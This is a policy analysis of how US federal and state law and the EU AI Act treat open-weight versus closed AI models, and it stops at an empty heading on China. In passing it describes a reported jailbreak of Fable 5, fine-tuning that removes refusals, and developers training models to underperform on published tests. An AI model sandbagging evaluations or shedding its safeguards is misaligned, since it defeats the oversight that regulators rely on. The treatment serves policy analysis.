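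The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* assumes something like the second reading when it warns that mandatory testing could significantly restrict open models. This is plausible because Anthropic has proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground aircraft, to screen advanced models before release.

The same test could also be harder for open developers to pass, because a closed developer can point to safeguards that an open developer loses on release. This would be fair if officials tested how well those safeguards worked in practice, but not if they took them on trust.

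Waiting for demonstrated harm before restricting a model is more reasonable for hacking than for biology, where the first harm might be a pandemic. Restricting models based on test results avoids that risk, but it would also block some models that would never have hurt anyone.

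## How has the United States treated open models?

Federal law does not require AI developers to test a model before they publish its weights. Since 2023, federal officials have studied open-weight models, encouraged them, and left them out of controls written for closed models. The strictest federal measure, in June 2026, led Anthropic to take two closed models offline. California and New York laws cover both open and closed models, but mostly require developers to publish information.

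### Biden's order and the request for advice

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a set of instructions to federal agencies on AI. It required companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion) to tell the government about the training, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. This applied whether or not they planned to publish the weights. Biden asked only for advice on models whose weights were already widely available. He gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public about their risks and benefits and to recommend a policy.

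The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, handled the work. It received more than 300 comments and published its report on 30 July 2024.

NTIA assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk that open-weight models add beyond that of closed models and existing technology. The evidence of harm was clearest for sexual images of children and non-consenting adults, which people were already making with open image models. There was less evidence on weapons and cyberattacks, and it was more disputed. NTIA also found that open-weight models benefit research, competition and users who don't want to send private data to another company. It concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were needed or that they would never be needed.

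NTIA therefore recommended monitoring instead of immediate restrictions. Officials would collect evidence, partly by testing leading models and tracking the gap between closed and open ones. They would set thresholds for each kind of risk, and if the evidence crossed one, they could restrict access to the weights of certain models or choose a milder remedy.

The plan's main weakness was that NTIA left others to set the thresholds, so nobody could say in advance what would trigger action. The plan also depended on dangerous abilities appearing in closed models before open-weight ones. They generally have, but a lag of four to eight months leaves little time to write a rule and bring it into force.

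President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. The revocation ended the reporting duty, and no agency was required to set the thresholds that NTIA had recommended.

### Export controls on closed weights

A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Most of the rule dealt with chips, but it also introduced the first export control on model weights. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Developers would have needed a licence to send these weights to many foreign customers.

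Published weights stayed outside the rule, in line with the publication exclusion. BIS judged that the economic and social benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being, partly because open-weight models were behind the best closed ones. Tech Policy Press gives a more practical reason: nobody can contain weights once they have spread around the world. BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since controlling them would have achieved little.

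That is a good reason not to control weights that are already public, but it doesn't explain why a developer should be free to publish new weights for everyone when sending them to one foreign customer might have required a licence.

The weights control never had much practical effect. The GAO, the congressional watchdog, says companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of BIS told enforcement staff not to apply it.

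The announcement did not repeal the control, however, which remained in the regulations for another year and a half. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the GAO to decide whether the announcement legally counted as a rule. BIS removed the weights control on 19 November 2026 as part of a new rule about Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

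### Encouragement in the 2025 Action Plan

In July 2025, the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that treated open models as a national asset. The administration argued that start-ups can build on them without depending on one supplier, that businesses and agencies with sensitive data can run them privately, and that academics need them for research. It also wanted American open models to become a worldwide standard before Chinese ones did.

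The plan left developers to choose between open and closed release. It called on agencies to make it easier for start-ups and universities to get computing power, and on NTIA, which had recommended monitoring open models a year earlier, to help small businesses adopt them. It also directed CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate leading models for national security risks and examine Chinese models for censorship. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025 as a result.

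The plan placed no duties on open developers and set out no circumstances in which the government would restrict a release, a possibility NTIA had kept open. The administration was concerned about dangerous models, but it was relying on tests without deciding what should happen if they revealed alarming capabilities.

### The executive order of June 2026

By spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos models had shown that AI could find serious software flaws, and the Trump administration was considering reviewing such models before release. Trump cancelled the first version of an order because he thought it could make American companies less competitive. More than a week later, on 2 June, he signed a narrower one, Executive Order 14409. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, Trump's outside adviser David Sacks had got the testing period shortened and kept the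 review voluntary, although some officials wanted it mandatory.

The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design the following procedure:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of its ability to attack computers.
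2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of vital services can strengthen their defences early.

A separate part of the order created a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to find software flaws, check them and distribute patches. Together these steps resemble coordinated disclosure, in which suppliers learn of a flaw before the public does. They would suit an open release well, since defenders need the head start most when nobody can withdraw the model.

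The order leaves two gaps in its safeguards for open releases. The NSA's test covers only cyber ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but dangerous in biology would not qualify. And the 30 days run before trusted partners get the model, but the order sets no minimum period between their access and publication. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that Representative Don Beyer, co-chair of the congressional AI caucus, complained that companies could still release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation or review". He also wanted to know what officials would do about any threat they found.

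Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for a clause against compulsory licensing. The clause provides that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or advance clearance for developing, publishing or distributing a model. That is weaker than the prohibition Axios describes, and another section leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department therefore kept its power to require licences under a different law, and it used that power ten days later.

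### The directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June, the Commerce Department informed Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The rule also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

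According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic later said that researchers at Amazon had reported the method, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

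Anthropic wrote that the method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. It argued that no company can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by the leading developers. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models if a law set out a fair, transparent procedure based on technical facts.

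Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But the government's letter contained nothing that would let anyone check whether the company was wrong, and Anthropic said officials had given only verbal evidence. Courts had found the same fault in the encryption rules, which let officials refuse a licence on very broad grounds.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Export controls normally apply when a controlled item moves to another country or a foreign person, but Fable 5's weights stayed on American servers. Tech Policy Press points out that only access to the model's abilities crossed the border. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS itself had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Similar reasoning applies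 to access to a model, although this is not quite the same as access to a processor.

The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert records. Fable 5 returned gradually. The government cleared Mythos 5 for American organisations first, and Anthropic had to negotiate wider access.

Officials stopped access worldwide within hours with one letter, and they were able to restore it less than three weeks later. If the weights had been public, the publication exclusion would probably have put them outside the Commerce Department's authority.

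### The unpublished framework

On 4 August, officials met technology companies to present the voluntary review that Trump had ordered. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish it. It was still unpublished in September, a month after officials had finalised it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders know about its contents only from journalists and their sources.

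Ramkumar (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the White House framework asks developers to submit only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability for review. It exempts open-weight models from American companies such as Nvidia. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google most, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. They also thought companies and officials could disagree about what counts as state of the art. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported the exemption.

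Axios reported a more specific provision, that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after their release. That wording alone would not exempt developers from submitting models before release. The two reports are compatible if the document contains both provisions, but nobody can check this without the text.

The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, cites sources familiar with the discussion who said officials told companies at the meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Mitchell also reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and two cabinet members the week before. The administration had favoured open models for at least a year by then, although the timing invites suspicion because Nvidia gains from them.

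People across the political spectrum criticised the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the test but saw none for hiding how the programme works. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a similar complaint, and Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the document. Chilson's distinction is sensible. Companies would know from published rules which models to submit and what might happen next, but a developer could use published test questions to train a model to deliberately do badly on them.

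Companies may also feel pressure to take part in the review even though it is voluntary. Industry executives told the Journal that skipping it would be risky, particularly if a safety problem emerged later. The June directive had just shown what the government could do to a closed model. Developers of open models have less reason to fear such an order, so they would feel less pressure to join a voluntary review even if officials removed the exemption.

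### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, to set up internal teams that check these controls, and to accept outside audits. Trump called the arrangement "self-policing", and the commitments are voluntary.

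The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In December, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Companies made these promises, so they can also apply to open models. Meta and Nvidia could apply all the training controls to a model whose weights they intend to publish, and an auditor could inspect the tests they ran before publishing it. But neither company can monitor how a model is used on other people's machines. Chinese developers and the many smaller American companies that publish models did not sign.

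### Congress and Chinese models

The main bill on open models, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152), would promote them. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced it on 27 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026). It passed a House subcommittee five days later, and no further vote is on record. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

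According to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the Commerce Department would identify what keeps people from using American open models and work with companies to remove those barriers. It would also examine models from "foreign adversaries" for inaccuracy, censorship, weak safeguards against misuse (including help with chemical or biological weapons), and risks to personal data and supply chains. It would publish the results, along with a comparison of these models with American open models on cost, capabilities and popularity.

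Public assessments would help businesses that now choose between models with little independent information. But the bill directs the safety assessment at foreign models, and a dangerous ability, such as helping a criminal with a pathogen, is just as dangerous in an American one. Censorship and hidden loyalties are better reasons to treat Chinese models separately.

The administration has considered stronger action against Chinese models. Axios reports that in 2025 the administration considered an executive order that would have let American companies host these models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The Commerce Department considered placing the models' developers on the Entity List, which would have required a licence for many dealings with them. Security agencies discussed a public warning against using Chinese models. By August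 2026, the government had adopted none of these measures, and officials were still debating what to do.

Some states have acted on a smaller scale. Texas barred the Chinese company DeepSeek's app from government devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed within weeks. These bans mainly concern an app that sends data to China, and they don't stop a private company from downloading DeepSeek's weights and running them on its own computers.

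### California's vetoed bill

The most serious American attempt to regulate the release of powerful models was California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The bill would have required developers to assess whether such a model could cause or substantially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million in damage. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

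Two further duties alarmed open developers. The first would have required them to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model. Developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers, so the bill initially appeared to outlaw open weights. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, argued in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might switch off. By then, lawmakers had limited the duty to copies that the developer controlled, so a company that published its weights would have had to be able to shut down its own service but not copies run by others.

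The second duty was for developers to take reasonable care that derivatives, the bill's term for copies and modified versions of a model, would not cause critical harm either. If a company published a covered model and a stranger spent $50,000 on fine-tuning to remove its refusals and make it better at virology, the result would still have been a derivative of the company's model. Only someone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, and used a correspondingly large amount of computing, would have become the responsible developer instead.

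This was a more serious problem for open release than the shutdown duty. Casper and colleagues later concluded that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so no developer could have guaranteed the behaviour of every derivative. But under the bill, a court would have asked what a careful developer would have done, rather than requiring a guarantee, and tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss would have been good evidence of care. The duty would have been easy to meet for a model without dangerous underlying abilities, but for a model that had them it might have amounted to a ban on publishing the weights, a result the bill's supporters could reasonably have wanted.

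Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to basing the law on a model's size and cost, not to its treatment of open models. He thought this approach could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting.

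### Transparency laws in California and New York

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but replaces most of the earlier bill's duties with disclosure. It took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to drop the ban and otherwise bring the bill closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

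| What an open developer must do | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before publishing weights | Assess the risks and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a report on the model and, if a large company, its safety framework | Much the same as in California |
| If the model is too dangerous | Not release it | Disclose its assessment, if a large company | Disclose its assessment, if a large company |
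| For copies that others modify | Take reasonable care in advance | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| After a serious incident | Report it within 72 hours | Report it within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report it within 72 hours |

SB 53 defines a large company as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must explain in its framework how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and California can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. Smaller developers of equally powerful models only have to publish basic information about those models.

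SB 53 covers open release, because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. It also partly accounts for marginal risk, since developers need not count a model's answers as a catastrophic risk if people could find substantially similar information in public sources other than AI models.

In practice the reporting duty is lighter for open developers because they are less likely to learn that someone has used their model in an attack. A company that runs a closed model may find evidence in its own records, but one that has published its weights may have to rely on news reports, if anyone identifies the model at all. The requirement to assess a model in advance matters more for open weights, but both laws still allow a developer to publish a model after disclosing a serious danger. Critics of SB 1047 got most of what they wanted, though its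 supporters gained information they could use to argue for stricter rules.

The federal government may still challenge these laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation.

### Why closed models have faced tighter federal controls

The federal government has sometimes treated open and closed models alike. Biden's reporting requirement applied to both, as do the promises in the White House Accord. But whenever the government has gone beyond reports and promises, it has singled out closed models.

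| Federal measure | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023–2025) | Reports on the most powerful models | The same reports, and a study of published weights |
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025, never enforced) | Licence to export the most powerful weights | Exempt |
| AI Action Plan (2025) | No duty | No duty, and support for wider use |
| Commerce Department directive (June 2026) | Licence for foreigners to use two models | Not affected |
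| Voluntary review (August 2026) | Requested for the models best at hacking | Reportedly exempt |

Officials and their supporters have justified sparing open models by arguing that restrictions could slow American innovation and leave the world market to China, and would not bring back weights people already have. The law also played a part, since the Commerce Department regulates exports but has long treated published material as outside its rules.

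Capability is a better justification than any of these. British and American officials tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found it far behind the leading American models at hacking. Officials would have had little reason that summer to include an open-weight model in a review limited to the most dangerous models.

But that doesn't justify a separate exemption. The NSA's threshold would already exclude any model, open or closed, that was not very good at hacking. An exemption for open models would matter only for those that pass the threshold, which are the ones most useful to review. Officials could act against Fable 5 after its release and later change their minds, but they would have to act on an open model before its weights are published.

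The exemption could also encourage developers to publish their weights, which is harder to reverse than keeping them private. A developer whose model was close to the threshold could publish to avoid the review. OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to do this because they earn their money by selling access. Publishing would cost less for a company such as Nvidia, which profits when other people run its models.

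The strongest objection to including open models is that the review is voluntary and Chinese companies would not take part. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios. He thinks Chinese models should be handled through rules on access and government purchasing. If only American developers submitted their open models, their releases would be delayed while Moonshot and Alibaba published without review.

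But the order limits the government's initial access to 30 days, and much of the testing could happen while the developer is finishing the model. Z.ai, a Chinese company, chose to hold back GLM-5.3 for two weeks for similar reasons. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies, because the order still burdens their closed American competitors. His concern is plausible but probably secondary, since customers seem to choose Chinese models mainly because the models are cheap and anyone can run them without permission.

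## How does European Union law treat open models?

European Union law treats open and closed models alike once they are powerful enough, whereas US federal controls have mostly not applied to open models. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, excuses developers of open models from some paperwork, but not if their model poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

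### Systems and models

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems, the products that people build around models, such as chatbots. Article 2(12), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are put to high-risk uses, involve banned practices or have transparency duties. An open-source chatbot must therefore tell people that they are talking to a machine. The law firm Orrick's note *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exemption "surprisingly limited".

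The main guide for models is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They generally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce language, images or video. A model that can only play chess or transcribe speech doesn't count, however much computing its training took. A developer who uploads a model to a public site for download as part of a commercial activity places it on the EU market, even if the developer is in China and charges nothing.

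### What counts as free and open-source

The current legal text, the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires an open model's licence to let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must publish the weights, the design and information on how to use the model, but need not publish the training data or code, so this test is looser than the Open Source AI Definition.

As the Commission reads the licence condition, a licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, requires a new agreement above a certain number of users, or demands a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Under *Recital 103*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, developers also lose the exemption if they charge for a model or profit from it in other ways, such as using people's personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. They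 may still sell optional support or a premium version, as long as the basic model stays free.

The guidelines are more lenient about safety restrictions. A licence may forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and don't unfairly single out particular users. So a use-restricted licence could qualify under EU law even though the Open Source Initiative would reject it. But the guidelines also say that a licence should allow use without restrictions beyond credit to the author and sharing on similar terms. A developer whose licence forbids many uses can't be sure which passage the Commission would apply.

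### Duties that remain

An open licence exempts developers from three duties, but they must still publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, which includes honouring authors' refusals to let others mine their work. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that these duties remain because publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal what data it learned from or how the developer respected copyright.

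| Duty | Under 10²³ operations | 10²³ to 10²⁵, open licence | 10²³ to 10²⁵, other licence | Over 10²⁵, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for the authorities | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give information to companies building on the model | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based abroad | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
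| Publish a summary of the training data | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model | No | No | No | Yes |

The table shows the usual result, but the Commission can classify an unusually capable model as general-purpose even if it is below the lower threshold, and can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk. Models that reached the market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

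### The exception for systemic risk

The upper threshold, 10²⁵ operations, is a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching it or learning that they will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the notice may be due before training begins.

The threshold creates only a presumption. A developer can argue, for instance with benchmark results, that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, but it must meet all the duties while the Commission decides. It can't avoid the classification by citing its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as reducing a systemic risk, not as proof that there is none.

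The chairs who led the drafting of the safety rules in the EU's Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them. In their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, they warn that the 10²⁵ threshold may not stay appropriate now that it covers more than a handful of models.

The Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, which suits closed models better than open ones. Developers of open-weight models could often argue that theirs are several months behind, but the danger of a published model depends on what people can do with it. Kimi K3, for example, could attack a weakly defended network despite being far behind the best American models. The Commission's power to designate a model for its impact may help, if it does so before the developer publishes the weights.

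### Three models under the rules

A university that trains a language model with one billion parameters on two trillion tokens would normally have no obligations under the rules for general-purpose models. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total is 1.2 × 10²² operations, about an eighth of the lower threshold. The Commission set this threshold higher than in an earlier draft, partly because the smaller models that the draft would have covered came from academics and research non-profits.

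Suppose the university then trains a model with seven billion parameters on five trillion tokens, which takes 2.1 × 10²³ operations. If it publishes the model free of charge under Apache 2.0, it needs only the copyright policy and the data summary. It may not need even those if the release is unconnected to any commercial activity. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide from the Hugging Face community, mentions full or partial exemptions for research models.

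A company publishes a much larger model under the MIT licence. The model uses 50 billion parameters for each token, about as many as Mistral Large 4, and the company trained it on 40 trillion tokens. The training took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the company has every duty in the table, although its licence is as free as the university's. The company could avoid the safety duties only by persuading the Commission that the model isn't among the most advanced.

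Another company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Its licence requires large businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, as the licences for Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3 do. The company therefore loses the open-source exemption and has to write the technical documents, but it has no systemic-risk duties. If it had used Apache 2.0, it would not have had to write the documents either. The choice of licence matters only between the two thresholds, because above 10²⁵ the duties are the same under any licence.

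If a licence clearly excludes use and distribution in the whole EU, but a European company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. "Provider" is the Act's term for whoever must carry out these duties.

### Who answers for a modified model

Someone who fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The Commission's usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 4 × 10²⁴. If the person fine-tuning the model can't find out or estimate the original figure, they use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

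The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach that limit and calls the test "primarily forward-looking". Fine-tuning this model on 300 million tokens of biology text, the amount used in the *Deep Ignorance* attack, would take about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than one forty-thousandth of the limit. Removing the model's refusals would take far less computation, so a stranger could do it without becoming the model's provider.

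The guidelines excuse the original developer from foreseeing how modifications above the one-third limit would affect the risk, which implies that the developer has to consider smaller ones in its own risk assessment. This resembles the duty for derivatives in California's vetoed SB 1047. The one-third test sensibly protects hobbyists from paperwork, but it is a poor measure of danger.

Anyone who crosses the limit has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model posed a systemic risk, the modified version does too, and whoever modified it takes on the safety duties.

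### Safety duties after the weights are public

Developers can show that they meet these duties by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its part on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to describe their safety procedures in a framework, settled at least two weeks before a release. Before release, they must also identify the systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. After release, they must keep testing and monitoring the model for as long as it is in use.

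Open developers can carry out all the duties that come before release, but the later ones are harder. They can't read what people ask a model on private machines, though they can follow security reports and public forums and test modified copies that others share. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* mentions a two-day deadline for reporting incidents that affect critical infrastructure, but an open developer can't report an incident it hasn't heard of. If it finds a serious fault, it can publish a corrected version and warn users, but the old copies will keep working.

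The assessment before release therefore has to catch most of the risks that monitoring would catch in a closed model. Signatories must consider, as far as they can foresee, how other software may change the effect of their safeguards. A developer that judged a risk acceptable only because a filter blocked dangerous answers would have to reassess it before publishing the weights. Adversarial fine-tuning, as in OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss, would provide the most convincing evidence. If the risk remained unacceptable, the developer couldn't publish the weights without breaching the Code. The duty to protect the weights from theft ends once the developer publishes them.

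The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* normally requires signatories to let independent experts evaluate a model, unless they show that it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. According to the Code, developers usually have enough information for that comparison only about their own models, though they may also have it about open ones. A developer could therefore avoid an outside evaluation by showing that its model is similarly safe to a compliant open model. The AI Office would need to watch for small differences in safety that add up over a series of such comparisons.

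According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the Code's copyright chapter requires most signatories to forbid copyright infringement in their acceptable-use policies, but open-source developers only have to warn users in the model's documentation. These developers can therefore comply without adding a use restriction to the licence.

Mistral signed the Code but Meta did not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The European Commission's list of signatories includes none of the main Chinese developers of open-weight models, though the Commission warns that new names may be slow to appear. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties, but they must show in some other way how they meet them and can expect more questions.

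### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information, test models, order changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.

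Mondaq describes two groups of requests. One covered safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Open developers below the systemic-risk threshold must also publish such a summary, so an open licence would not have protected them from this kind of request.

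Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients of the Commission's requests for information, and that in October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 firms. Arab 48 says the replies concerned safety, whereas Mondaq links that number to copyright and training data. The Commission had not named the companies, so outsiders couldn't tell how many publish weights. A request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law.

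The Commission has threatened stronger measures. On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For an open model, such an order could make the developer delete its download page and close its service, but it couldn't retrieve other people's copies. A developer with no staff or sales in Europe might also have little to fear from a fine.

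The European Commission is building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Open weights make this easier because the Commission can download the model and try to remove its safeguards, whereas it needs the developer's cooperation to examine a closed model thoroughly.

The Act applies less clearly to developers' internal experiments. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis for Chinese readers, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. It is therefore unclear whether the Act's duties covered the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The analysis still advises Chinese companies to apply safety controls throughout training and testing, in the expectation that regulators will move in that direction.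 The Commission's guidelines partly support this advice, because they treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Holistic AI's *EU AI Act* counts 36 changed articles and six new ones. The open-source exemption for general-purpose models remains, and the Commission's updated text of Article 53 shows no amendments.

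Other parts of the package also affect open systems. The package postpones the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems, including openly licensed ones, that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. The ban concerns systems, so it is easier to apply to someone who offers a "nudify" app than to the developer of the general image model inside it.

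### Too narrow or too wide?

Open-source groups think the exemption gives developers little. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* welcomes the Act's recognition of open source but warns that the exemptions are "not blank cheques". The French consultancy inno3 calls the exclusion of open AI "largely formal", because the duties on copyright and training data remain. Those duties are a burden for volunteers who assembled their data from thousands of sources. They are also reasonable for developers who want their model to be regarded as open, since users can learn little about a model's data from its weights.

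inno3 also makes the opposite complaint, that the Act defines openness too loosely. A developer can qualify without publishing its training data or giving others a practical way to reproduce the model. inno3 fears "open washing", in which companies call a model open while restricting its use, and cites Llama as an example. The Commission's 2025 guidelines answer part of this objection by disqualifying licences with limits on the number of users, as Llama's had. They don't answer the part about data, for which a summary is a weak substitute.

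In *Free Software and AI openness* (2024), the Free Software Foundation Europe objects to licences that claim to be free and open-source but add restrictions, because such licences may be incompatible with one another. By tolerating safety terms, the Commission could encourage more such licences. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing a standard licence such as Apache 2.0 and putting safeguards in the model.

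People worried about misuse might object that a small open model specially trained in virology could be dangerous and still fall below 10²⁵ operations. Governor Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047. This is an objection to the threshold rather than to the open-source exemption, because a closed model of the same size also escapes the systemic-risk duties. Abolishing the exemption would give the authorities technical documents about the virology model, including its test results, but would not require its developer to make it safer. Designating the model as a systemic risk would require that, but the Commission would have to learn of the model in time.

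## How does China promote and control open models?

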